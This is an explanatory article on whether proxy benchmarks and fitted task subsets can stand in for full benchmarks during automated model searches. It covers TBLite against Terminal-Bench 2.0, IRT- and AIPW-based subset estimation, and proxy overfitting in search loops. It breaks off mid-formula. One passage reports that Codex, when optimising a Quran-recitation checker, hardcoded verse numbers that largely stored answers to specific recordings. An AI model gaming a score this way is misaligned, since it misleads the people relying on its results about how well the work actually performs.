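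OpenThoughts-TBLite (TBLite) is an easier set of 100 terminal tasks designed as a proxy for Terminal-Bench 2.0. According to *OpenThoughts-TBLite Evaluation Environment* (2026), part of the documentation for the open-source agent project hermes-agent, TBLite's creators set the difficulty by testing Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. Haiku solved 40 of the tasks at least 70% of the time and only 8 less than 10% of the time. TBLite runs 2.6 to 8 times faster than Terminal-Bench 2.0.

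The same documentation calls TBLite a subset of Terminal-Bench 2.0. It can't be, because it has 100 tasks and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89. The official registry entry, the OpenThoughts Agent team's *OpenThoughts-TBLite*, lists all 100 tasks and describes them as a benchmark in its own right. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang et al., 2026), a paper by some of TBLite's creators, calls them "Terminal-Bench style tasks" that serve as a fast proxy. This matters because a separate set of tasks can remain wrong about a candidate however large it is, whereas a random subset becomes a more accurate guide as it grows.

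### When a gain on the easy tasks seems to vanish

An apparent example of such an error comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which trained several Qwen models to work in a terminal by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completing tasks. Ai2's *TMax 2B*, the page for the smallest model in the first release, reports that training raised the model's score from 5.7% to 11.8% on TBLite but only from 2.3% to 2.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

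The gain on TBLite is 2.9 standard errors, though the 11.8% is probably a little too high because Ai2 picked this checkpoint for doing best on TBLite. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is 0.6 points with a standard error of 1.2, so it could be noise, but a model this weak could hardly have shown a clear gain there. Training multiplied the odds of success on TBLite by about 2.2. The same improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.0 would have raised the score from 2.3% to about 4.9%. The measured score is 2 points lower than that, or about 1.7 standard errors, so the data are compatible both with no gain and with a gain that carried over in full. When scores are this close to zero, a flat result on the full benchmark is weak evidence that the proxy was wrong.

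The project's later results look much better. The revised version of *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes using a stronger language model to find and repair faults in the training tasks. Most of the tasks had automatic checks that were too easy to pass. The table shows scores before and after training in both versions of the paper. The untrained models' scores also differ between versions because the evaluation setup changed, so comparisons are safest within one version.

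| Model size | First release, TBLite | First release, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Revised, TBLite | Revised, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 5.7 → 11.8 | 2.3 → 2.9 | 7.1 → 18.2 | 1.5 → 9.4 |
| 4B | 31.8 → 42.6 | 16.6 → 18.9 | 33.6 → 54.3 | 16.5 → 25.1 |
| 9B | 41.9 → 57.2 | 21.1 → 27.2 | 49.4 → 65.6 | 21.0 → 33.0 |
| 27B | 70.8 → 68.6 | 39.6 → 42.7 | 74.2 → 77.4 | 42.7 → 44.9 |

In the revised version, both scores rose for all four models, including the smallest, but the sizes of the gains still don't match. The 4B model gained nearly twice as much as the 2B model on TBLite, but the two gained about the same on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In the first release, the 27B model got slightly worse on TBLite and improved on Terminal-Bench 2.0, though both changes are within the error. A pass-or-fail benchmark is most sensitive to a change in the odds when the score is near 50%, and the 27B model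 is closer to that on Terminal-Bench 2.0 than on TBLite, so the easier proxy has lost its statistical advantage for a model this strong.

### What a correlation of 0.911 leaves open

TBLite's scores have a correlation of 0.911 with those on Terminal-Bench 2.0. This is the main published evidence for TBLite, and hermes-agent cites it without naming the models used to calculate it. As with HELM, a high correlation is better evidence that the proxy can rank very different models than that it can judge single edits. Strong models beat weak ones on nearly any set of terminal tasks, but the candidates in a search are about equally able, so the correlation between their scores on the two benchmarks will be lower.

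Statisticians call this range restriction, and a standard formula estimates its effect. Let *r* be the correlation in the reference group, and let *u* be the standard deviation of the candidates' proxy scores divided by that of the reference group's. If full scores are a linear function of proxy scores plus scatter, and the scatter is equally large in both groups, the correlation among the candidates is

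*r*′ = *u r* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*² *r*²)

The squared correlation is the share of the variance in full scores that the proxy explains. Narrowing the range multiplies the explained variance, *r*², by *u*² and leaves the unexplained part, 1 − *r*², as it was. If the candidates vary one fifth as much as the reference models, then *u* = 0.2 and

*r*′ = 0.182 / √(0.170 + 0.033) ≈ 0.40

For a search, the more useful number is how often the proxy picks the better of two candidates. When both scores follow a normal distribution, this probability is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is their correlation. It is 86% for a correlation of 0.911 and 63% for a correlation of 0.40, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even before any narrowing, a high correlation leaves a fair number of pairs in the wrong order. *ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of difficult optimisation problems from programming contests, compared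 its full and lite versions on 73 results. The ordinary correlation was 0.917, but the Kendall correlation, which is based on the order of pairs, was 0.696, so the two versions agreed on the order of about 85% of the pairs.

Raoof and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B separately on each of 95 data sources, using 10,000 examples from each, which produced models like the candidates in an automated search. They tested every model on both TBLite and the full benchmark. The correlation between the two benchmarks, calculated from their published scores, is about 0.49 across all 95 models. It is about 0.13 among the 43 that scored at least 15% on TBLite, from which a search would choose its winner. Noise causes much of this drop. The TBLite scores of those 43 models have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, while a typical single score has a standard error of about 1.6. TBLite may therefore test roughly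 the right abilities and still be unable to rank these models.

Some of the disagreements are larger. In one experiment that mixed data from the best sources, the 16-source mixture had the highest TBLite score in its group, 19.2%, but the lowest Terminal-Bench 2.0 score, 4.1%. The 8-source mixture scored 15.9% on TBLite and 8.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so a search relying on TBLite would have chosen a model that solves about half as many of the full benchmark's tasks. With a 32B model and ten times as much data, however, the 8-source mixture scored higher on both benchmarks.

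A proxy can also miss a real improvement. When Raoof and colleagues kept only the longer training examples and held the total amount of text constant, the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 7.1% to 10.9%, about two standard errors. The TBLite score rose by 1.3 points, well within its error, so a filter that required a clear gain on TBLite would have discarded the change. Raoof and colleagues reduced the risk of both mistakes by ranking their options on an average of three benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 itself.

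TBLite looks better in the Tmax experiments. Ivison and colleagues trained the same 9B model on 13 different datasets and tested each version on TBLite and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Across these 13 versions and the untrained model, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.86. Only one dataset moved the scores in opposite directions. It raised TBLite by 3.1 points, which is within the error, and lowered Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 4.6, which is probably outside it. The datasets varied widely in their effects, and some barely helped. Among the ten models that scored above 59% on TBLite, the correlation falls to about 0.57. The Amazon campaign shows a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. The internal and leaderboard scores in its table have a correlation of 0.88, but they moved in opposite directions in the last round.

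A low correlation can be just as misleading when the models' scores span a narrow range. *TerminalWorld* (2026) tests models on tasks from real-world terminal work and reports a correlation of only 0.20 between their scores on these tasks and on Terminal-Bench 2.0. GPT-5.5 solved nearly 83% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Kimi K2.6 only 66.7%, but Kimi K2.6 did better on the real-world tasks, where GPT-5.5 solved 53.5%. However, all the models scored between 57% and 83% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.20 in this group would correspond to about 0.71 in a group that varied five times as much. Terminal-Bench 2.0 could therefore be a reasonable guide to which models can do real terminal work at all, even if it ranks the leading models poorly.

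## Predicting the full score from a small subset of its tasks

The simplest way to avoid a proxy with the wrong tasks is to draw the tasks from the full benchmark. A random subset has the right mix of tasks on average. Researchers have tried to get more accuracy from fewer tasks by studying how earlier models did on each one. The resulting fitted subsets are often much more accurate than random ones for models that resemble the earlier models, but they can fail badly for stronger models, which are what an automated search is meant to find.

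### Four ways to choose a subset

Simple random sampling gives every task the same chance of selection, and the estimate of the full score is the share of sampled tasks that the model solves. If the model's result on each task never varies, the standard error is smaller than usual because the sample is part of the benchmark whose score it estimates. For *n* tasks out of *N*, the usual standard error is multiplied by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)). This correction is negligible for 100 questions out of 14,000, but it matters on small benchmarks. For a model that solves 40% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a random sample of 45 of the 89 tasks has a standard error of about 5.2 points instead of 7.3.

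Stratified sampling divides the benchmark into types of task and draws a set number from each. Suppose a model solves 80% of logic puzzles and 20% of ciphers, and each type makes up half the benchmark. A simple random sample of 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 points, partly because it may contain too many or too few ciphers. A sample with 50 of each has a standard error of 4 points.

Clustering needs a table of past results, with a row for each model and a column for each task. It groups tasks that the same models solved, then keeps one task from the middle of each group, called an anchor point, and weights it by the size of the group. If a group contains 5% of the benchmark, solving its anchor adds 5 points to the estimated score. The method therefore assumes that a new model that solves the anchor would also solve the rest of the group.

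Item response theory (IRT), which also needs past results, comes from educational testing. Its two-parameter version gives the probability that model *l* solves task *i* as

P(*l* solves *i*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*ᵢ*θ*ₗ + *β*ᵢ))

Here *θ* is the model's ability. For each task, *α* is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and *β* sets the difficulty, since a model has an even chance of success when *θ* = *β*/*α*. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 2, the chance rises from 12% at an ability of 0 to 88% at an ability of 2. With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.5, it rises only from 38% to 62%, so a single result on such a task is much weaker evidence of the model's ability. In versions with several abilities, *θ* and *α* are lists of numbers, and *α* shows which abilities the task requires.

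Researchers first estimate *α* and *β* for every task from the past results. They then run a new model on a few tasks, find the ability value that best fits its results, and use the formula to predict its chance of solving each task it did not attempt.

### A hundred questions instead of 14,000

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used IRT to shrink several popular benchmarks. Their best-known result is for MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. They collected the results of 395 models, fitted the IRT model on three quarters of them, and chose 100 questions by clustering the questions' IRT parameters. For recent models left out of the fit, the estimated score differed from the true score by 1.9 points on average. For a model that scores around 60%, the estimate from a simple random sample of 100 questions would be off by about 4 points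 on average, and matching their accuracy would take more than 400 questions.

The recent models in that test all came out within three weeks of each other, so they may not have been far ahead of the earlier ones. Maia Polo and colleagues also tried 40 models specialised in areas such as code, biology or finance. Clustering on past results alone became less accurate for these models, while the IRT versions lost only a little accuracy. The researchers warned that a rapid increase in capabilities could cause extrapolation errors, and recommended regularly updating the chosen questions using results from newer models.

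### When the new models are stronger

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using results from at least 84 models on each. Each method estimated a new model's full score from its results on 50 tasks. In one test, the new models were a random quarter of all the models. In the other, they were the top 30%, and the methods learned from the weaker half. The table shows the average error in points for six of the methods.

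| Method | New models similar to the old ones | New models stronger than the old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples plus regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| IRT combined with anchor points | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 |

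The second method picks tasks at random, then fits a ridge regression (a linear regression that keeps its weights small) on the earlier models' results to predict the full score from those tasks. It did better than the IRT method for models similar to the earlier ones. Searching through 10,000 random samples for the best one hardly improved it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from learning to convert the subset's results into a full score, and little from choosing the subset.

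For stronger models, the same regression had nearly three times the error of a plain average. One reason is that a regression pulls its estimates towards the average of the models it was fitted on, as the shrinkage formula does with candidates' scores. Suppose the earlier models average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a 50-task score has a standard error of about 7. The best prediction keeps only two thirds of the distance between a new model's score and that average. This adjustment is right for another model from the same group, because a very high score is probably partly luck. But a much better model that would solve 80% of the full benchmark will get an estimate of about 70% on average.

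Adding tasks barely helped the regression, although it should weaken this pull. With 200 tasks, the regression's error on stronger models was still 11.1 points, while the plain average's error had fallen to 2.0. On some benchmarks, the regression fit 200 weights to the results of fewer than 50 models, so it probably learned patterns that held only among the weaker models.

### Correcting a random sample

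Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), a statistical method that Zhang and colleagues adapted to benchmarks, held up better. It starts with the plain average of a random sample and corrects it if the sample seems easier or harder than the rest of the benchmark. For each new model, it fits a regression on the sampled tasks that predicts the model's result on a task from the earlier models' results on the same task. It then uses this regression to predict the results on the tasks that the new model never attempted. The estimate of the full score is

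*F̂* = *s̄* + (1 − *n*/*N*) × (*ḡ*_rest − *ḡ*_sample)

where *s̄* is the share of sampled tasks that the model solved, and *ḡ*_sample and *ḡ*_rest are the average predictions for the sampled tasks and for the remaining ones.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks and a candidate solves 46 of a random 100. The predictions average 46% on those 100 tasks but 40% on the other 900, because the earlier models solved a larger share of the sampled tasks. The correction is 0.9 × (40 − 46) = −5.4 points, which lowers the estimate from 46% to 40.6%.

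If the candidate is much stronger than the earlier models and every prediction is 10 points too low, the error appears in both averages and cancels. If the earlier results don't help predict the candidate's, the two averages will be about equal and the estimate will stay close to the plain score. So AIPW can lose its advantage on an unusual model without becoming heavily biased.

However, the gain is modest. AIPW reduces the variance by at most *ρ*²/(1 + *n*/*N*), where *ρ* is the correlation between the predicted and actual results on individual tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 and a tenth of the tasks sampled, the reduction is at most 23% of the variance, or about 12% of the typical error. In the test on stronger models, AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but it reduced the error by an average of only 12.6% with 50 tasks and 2.3% with 200.

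Running more tasks was more effective. On the stronger models, a plain average of 100 tasks had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for AIPW with 50. Zhang and colleagues write that doubling the tasks made the plain average better than every other method even on similar models, but this contradicts their own average errors, which were 3.3 points for the plain average with 100 tasks and 2.9 for the regression with 50.

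### Whether the ranking survives

These errors are in the level of the score, but a search depends mainly on the ranking. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) measured both in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. Their method selects questions whose results help predict the full score but overlap little with one another, then applies a regression that also accounts for pairs of questions. The table gives their results on seven benchmarks, using 30 earlier models and 10% of the questions. The test on stronger models again used the weaker half to predict the top 30%. The shares of model pairs in the right order are calculated from the published Kendall correlations.

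| Method | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models | Pairs in the right order, similar models | Pairs in the right order, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected questions plus regression | 1.9 | 11.4 | 92% | 76% |
| IRT combined with anchor points | 2.4 | 4.3 | 90% | 87% |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 11.7 | 87% | 84% |
| Random sample, plain average | 3.5 | 3.8 | 88% | 88% |
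| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.6 | 88% | 88% |

The method that ranked similar models best was the worst of these five at handling stronger models. Only AIPW did better than the plain random sample, and the difference was within the margin of error. Fitting on the bottom 70% of models instead of the bottom half helped only a little. The new models' scores then started where the old models' scores ended, but the regression still had an error of 8.6 points and ranked only 79% of pairs correctly.

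Within a known range, though, the fitted method saves a lot of computation. By the formula for simple random sampling, a plain average would need about 27% of the questions to match the accuracy that the regression achieved with 10%. The regression failed when the new models differed in strength from those used to fit it, but it still worked on unfamiliar families. When Bowyer and colleagues left out a whole family, such as Qwen or Llama, the regression's error stayed at 1.9 points, compared with 3.3 for the plain average.

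Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, keep random sampling but try to avoid unlucky draws. Their method, BestRand, has four steps:

1. Draw a random pool of tasks four times as large as the subset, and run five earlier models on it.
2. Calculate each model's average score on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random subsets from the pool, and calculate the five models' averages on each.
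4. Keep the subset whose averages are closest to those of the pool.

On 44 text benchmarks, with 10% of the tasks, BestRand reduced the average error from 3.2 points with plain random sampling to 2.7. On 10 agent benchmarks, the error fell from 5.5 to 4.8. BestRand also had a lower error than random sampling when the five earlier models were weak and the new ones strong (1.7 points versus 2.0). The comparison with fitted methods is less convincing, because the main experiments gave every method the results of five earlier models, which is very few for fitting a regression. With hundreds or thousands of earlier models, the best fitted methods did about as well as BestRand.

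A search will probably benefit less than these figures suggest. BestRand mainly guards against subsets that are too easy or too hard for all models, and an error that all candidates share doesn't change which one wins. BestRand is more useful when the keep filter has a fixed threshold.

### Smaller task sets for agents

Subsets are most valuable for agent benchmarks, where a single task can cost several dollars to run, but these benchmarks have few tasks to spare. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping only the tasks that earlier agents solved in 30% to 70% of attempts. In the simplest IRT model, the information in one result is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success, so it is greatest when *p* is 50%. On seven benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks.

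On Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, the remaining tasks gave an average rank correlation of 0.92 with the full benchmark. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.81, and the worst gave 0.54. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, 39 tasks gave a correlation of 0.98 whether they were chosen by the rule or at random. SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, had only four tasks in the 30–70% range, too few for the rule to work.

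The best tasks to select also change as agents improve. Suppose a new agent has six times the earlier agents' odds of solving each task. A task with a 50% success rate now has an 86% success rate, and each result on it provides half as much information. A task that the rule discarded for its 10% success rate now has a 40% success rate, which makes it almost as informative as a task can be. Ndzomga notes that a large jump in capability can invalidate the chosen tasks, and recommends a full run when that happens.

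The possible saving also varies between benchmarks. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest task sets that would preserve the ranking of agents that operate a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.95 for agents whose results they had not used to choose the tasks. On the OSWorld benchmark, 50 of 295 tasks were enough, which cut evaluation time by 85%, but OSWorld 2.0 needed 52 of 63.

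These small sets may work even without careful selection. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a chosen set of 40 tasks put about 97% of pairs in the same order as the full benchmark while using 17% of the runs. But any set of 40 tasks with equal numbers from each category also kept most of the order.

### How far a search moves from known models

An automated search starts within the range of models used to fit the subset. Its first candidates are one edit away from the incumbent, which may closely resemble models with results on every task. But each kept edit is meant to improve the incumbent, so a successful search eventually leaves that range. The tests on stronger models jump straight from the weaker half to the top 30%, so they probably overstate the error after a few edits. Zhang and colleagues found that the error tended to grow as new models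 became less similar to the earlier ones, which suggests that a fitted proxy would get worse gradually during a search.

A candidate can also be unusual without being much stronger overall. If an edit adds cipher problems to the training data, the candidate may solve ciphers that only strong models solved before, while staying weak at everything else. An IRT model with a single ability parameter would then overestimate the candidate's general ability, and its predicted score would include credit for tasks that the candidate can't do.

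Small subsets are also unreliable for ranking models with similar full scores. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) measures how far apart two models' full scores must be for a subset to rank them consistently. With 10 MMLU questions, the *tinyBenchmarks* method needed a gap of 12.5 points. With 500 questions, both it and random sampling needed a gap of 2 points. Neither method is precise enough for a search in which a typical edit changes the score by a fraction of a point.

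A search that occasionally runs the full benchmark on a new incumbent can extend the known range by adding those results to the table and choosing the subset again. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of these methods, recommends testing subsets on newly released models and refreshing the subsets when they no longer separate models well. But one or two new incumbents among dozens of older models may have little influence on the fit, so the next candidate's estimate may still be wrong after refitting.

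### Fixed, fresh or fitted

A fixed random subset, stratified if the types of task are known, suits most routine comparisons in a search. All candidates attempt the same tasks, so the search can compare them task by task and reuse the incumbent's results. But every round uses the same tasks, so a subset that happens to favour one kind of candidate will favour it throughout the search.

Drawing a fresh random subset each round avoids this, but the incumbent then has to run again on the new tasks. That means nine evaluations instead of eight when a round has eight candidates, and two instead of one when it has a single candidate. A compromise that requires fewer evaluations is to use the fixed subset for most candidates and a fresh one when a candidate is about to replace the incumbent.

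A fitted subset is worth using when about 30 or more models have results on every task and the candidates will stay within those models' range. Bowyer and colleagues found that their method did poorly with very few earlier models but beat the other methods they tested when it had 30 or 50. They recommend it for uses such as tracking a training run's checkpoints or testing variations on a non-frontier model.

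The fit can also be used to choose different tasks for each model. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares a fixed subset with an adaptive test, which picks tasks to suit the model's estimated ability. The adaptive test should be more accurate for an individual model, but two candidates may then attempt different tasks, which loses much of the benefit of a paired comparison.

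*Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for new benchmarks with few past results. It uses only the tasks' text and reference answers to choose a subset that contains a similar task for every task in the benchmark. In experiments with 35 benchmarks and 18 frontier models, this reproduced the full scores better than methods based on past results, partly because 18 models were too few for a stable IRT fit.

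Once the incumbent scores higher than every model used in the fit, a plain average over a random sample of tasks is the safer estimate. AIPW can improve it slightly if the earlier models' results on each task are available, but running more tasks will usually help more if the budget allows.

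## What happens when a search keeps optimising the proxy

A proxy can rank ordinary candidates well but rank the candidates that a long search produces poorly. Early in a search, most gains on the proxy are real improvements. Once the easy improvements run out, the largest remaining gains may come from features that raise the proxy score without improving actual performance.

### Why more search can make the winner worse

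Each score has a part that both benchmarks share and a part that belongs to only one of them:

*P*(*x*) = *S*(*x*) + *U*(*x*)  and  *F*(*x*) = *S*(*x*) + *V*(*x*)

*S* is the ability that both benchmarks measure. *U* is whatever raises only the proxy score, such as a quirk of its tasks or a bonus in its scoring formula, and *V* is the equivalent for the full benchmark. If *U* and *V* hardly vary among ordinary candidates, the proxy ranks them correctly. But if a few candidates have a very large *U*, a search that tries enough candidates will find one and keep it, even if its *S* is poor.

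In this invented example, 199 out of every 200 candidates score the same on the proxy as on the full benchmark. Their scores average 40%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The remaining one in 200 scores 70% on the proxy because of a quirk in it, but only 30% on the full benchmark. The search draws candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

| Candidates tried | Chance that at least one benefits from the quirk | Winner's average proxy score | Winner's average full score |
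|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 45.9% | 43.9% |
| 50 | 22% | 51.9% | 43.0% |
| 200 | 63% | 62.0% | 36.7% |
| 700 | 97% | 69.4% | 30.6% |

Here, trying more than a few dozen candidates produces a worse winner, whereas with the winner's curse alone, trying more would still produce a better one on average. Checking the proxy in advance on 20 random candidates would probably not reveal the problem, since the benchmarks would agree perfectly in 90% of such checks.

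Building on the incumbent adds to the danger because later candidates inherit, and can extend, any quirk that helped the incumbent win. Akhbari calls the harm from selecting on a flawed proxy the "overfitting tax". It depends on the total number of candidates evaluated, so spreading them over more generations does not necessarily reduce it.

This is a form of Goodhart's law: once people use a measure as a target, it becomes a worse measure. You can't tell from the law how much a search can optimise a proxy before the proxy misleads. In the example, that depends on how rare the quirk is and on whether it adds more to the proxy score than real improvements can.

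### The Little Scientist

The most detailed recent measurements come from *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), in which an independent researcher had a language model write programs that find DNA motifs, the short recurring patterns where particular proteins attach to DNA. The full benchmark covers 53 proteins, while the proxy had only 15 items. A program's score on the full benchmark is the average chance that its motif matches a real binding sequence better than a random stretch of the human genome, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect program gets 1.

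Smith's agent followed an elaborate version of the scientific method, with written hypotheses, predictions and reviews of each result. To find out which parts helped, Smith preregistered an experiment comparing the complete agent with stripped-down versions. Later amendments brought the total to ten versions, or arms. Each arm had ten runs with a budget of 15 scored programs per run, though some runs went over. The preregistered outcome was the best proxy score, not how well that score carried over.

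The simplest arm, whose prompt contained little more than the problem, the scoring interface and the last attempt, clearly won on the proxy. Its runs' best scores averaged 0.891, compared with 0.803 for the complete agent. This lead disappeared on the full benchmark, where the simplest arm's best program scored 0.874 and the complete agent's scored 0.877.

In one run from another arm, the proxy score eventually reached 1.019. Smith tested three programs from this run on the full benchmark. An early one scored 0.816, one from the middle scored 0.844, and a late one, heavily optimised for the proxy, scored 0.699. This was the steepest fall within any run.

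Smith also tried the task with three open-source frameworks that evolve programs through mutation and selection, and with several variants of one of them. The top programs from the final phase of these runs scored about 1.0 on the proxy. On the full benchmark, they either scored 0.58 to 0.60, not far above guessing, or returned no motifs. Programs from the middle of the runs mostly scored between 0.83 and 0.87. The best full score in the study, 0.8819, came from a run whose proxy score peaked at only 0.8364.

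| Program | Proxy score | Full benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Best program written in a single attempt | 0.802 | 0.876 |
| Best program in the study | at most 0.836 | 0.882 |
| Late program from the run that reached 1.019 | up to 1.019 | 0.699 |
| Final champions of the evolutionary runs | about 1.0 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Final champion of one further run | 1.020 | no motifs returned |

The table exaggerates the pattern because the first two programs were chosen for their high full scores and the others for their high proxy scores. The 0.8819 is also the highest of nearly 500 full scores, so it is probably partly due to luck. Two repeats of the same kind of run had higher proxy peaks but scored only 0.805 and 0.702 on the full benchmark.

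The proxy had worked better in Smith's original search, before the experiment. The complete agent, given feedback on 15 proteins, wrote a program called DALE with a proxy score of about 0.85. DALE beat the standard tool by 0.040 on the other 117 proteins, almost exactly its margin on all 132.

### Selection without a loop

One might blame the loop for these failures, since an agent that reads its feedback round after round can learn the proxy's quirks. Smith tested this with programs that the model had written in a single attempt, with no feedback. There were two pools of them, 114 programs from one prompt and 88 from another. The test had four steps:

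1. Draw *N* programs at random from one pool.
2. Choose the program with the highest proxy score.
3. Look up its score on the full benchmark.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times for each value of *N* and average the results.

As *N* grew, the average full score fell in the first pool, but rose and then levelled off in the second. For most programs in the first pool, a higher proxy score went with a higher full score, but the program with the highest proxy score did badly on the full benchmark. A sample of 15 includes that program about one time in eight, and a sample of the whole pool always does. Choosing the program with the highest proxy score can therefore lower the full score without any iteration, as in the invented example. But the decline depends on a single bad program, and repeating the draw 5,000 times can't show how common such programs are.

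The study is also limited by having one author, one domain and one language model, and by using programs rather than trained models as candidates. The proxy score can exceed 1, which an average of probabilities can't, so it must include something else. This may be the speed bonus listed in the agent's feedback. If so, some of the late gains came from a bonus that isn't part of the full benchmark.

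Smith also calls the 15 proxy items synthetic when describing the experiment, but elsewhere describes them as data from real proteins that replaced an earlier synthetic test. If they were synthetic, some of the failures may come from the difference between synthetic and real DNA. If they were the 15 real proteins that DALE's search used, all of them are also among the full benchmark's 53, so the mismatch must come mainly from the scoring, the control sequences and the small number of proteins.

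### A protein search and a recitation checker

A similar collapse can happen when the proxy is a fitted model. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on variants close to natural green fluorescent protein to predict how brightly a variant glows. They then froze the model and used it to guide a search through a much wider range of variants. As the search moved away from the training examples, the predicted scores rose to about 5.6, while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

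The model failed outside the range it was fitted on, like the regressions that predict a full score from a subset of tasks. Selection itself pushed the candidates out of that range by favouring variants whose brightness the model overestimated. This is a single example, which Liu and colleagues use to motivate their own method.

Heavy optimisation did less damage in a study of software that checks recitations of the Quran. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write a program that takes an error-filled transcript of a recitation, identifies the verses recited and divides the transcript by verse. The score is the sum of three error rates, so lower is better, and a program that does nothing scores 2.0.

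The study had twelve main runs. In the first six, three for each agent, the agents optimised on all 258 recordings, and failure reports included the correct answers. Codex reached an average error of 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. But Codex's programs each contained 19 to 41 specific verse numbers, largely stored answers to particular recordings, while Claude Code's contained none. Because no recordings were held back, the scores couldn't show which programs were better at the task itself.

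For the other six runs, the researchers set aside 107 recordings for a final test and told both agents about it. They also removed the correct answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. Neither agent stored answers this time. The table shows the errors in these runs. Its last column leaves out errors in rejecting recordings that aren't recitations, because the final test had only two such recordings and each counted for 0.5.

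| Run | Error on the recordings used for optimisation | Error on the held-out recordings | Held-out error without rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

In two of the Codex runs, the optimised error was only about a tenth of the held-out error. The runs still ranked mostly the same on both sets of recordings, with 13 of the 15 pairs in the same order when rejection errors are excluded. Askarbekuly and colleagues describe Codex's extra optimisation as "wasted effort, not poison". They had expected its programs to do worse on new recordings, but apart from one failed rejection, the programs were slightly better on average than Claude Code's.

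The researchers made four changes at once, so it is unclear whether the agents stopped storing answers because they were told about the held-out recordings. Another of the changes, removing the correct answers from the failure reports, made storing them much harder anyway. Measuring the effect of disclosure would require an experiment that varied it alone.

### What happened when people reused test sets

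Researchers worried about overfitting to shared benchmarks long before AI agents ran the experiments. Thousands of papers have reported results on the same test images, and researchers could see which earlier ideas had raised the score. To measure the overfitting, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, closely following the original procedures. On the new test sets, accuracy fell by 3% to 15% for CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% for ImageNet.

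Despite these large drops, the models kept almost exactly the same order. Each point of improvement on the original test set came with a gain of more than one point on the new one. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old test images, later improvements should have been smaller on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder and that reuse of the old test set was an unlikely cause of the drops.

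Contestants on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, can check their progress repeatedly on a public leaderboard, but a separate private test set, used once, decides the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two rankings in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also reports that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though both can vary considerably.

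*MLE-bench* (2024) found that some Kaggle entries overfitted the public leaderboard, so it bases its benchmark on the private one. In a 2014 contest on detecting the Higgs boson, which had nearly 2,000 participants, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), that team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. A plot of its results had a sharp peak on the public data but not on the private data.

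Results are similar for fully automated tuning of training settings. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) found in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* that overfitting the validation score was common but usually mild. In about 10% of cases, though, the search chose settings that did worse on new data than the default or the first settings it had tried.

### Whether automated loops are different

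The older studies may understate the risk for automated loops, which can test hundreds of candidates overnight on a proxy with few tasks. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a standard result that shows how the number of trials and the number of tasks matter. Suppose a search could end with any of *M* models, each with a score between 0 and 1 on every task, and the proxy has *n* tasks. Then, with probability 1 − *δ*, the proxy scores of all *M* models are within

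√( ln(2*M*/*δ*) / (2*n*) )

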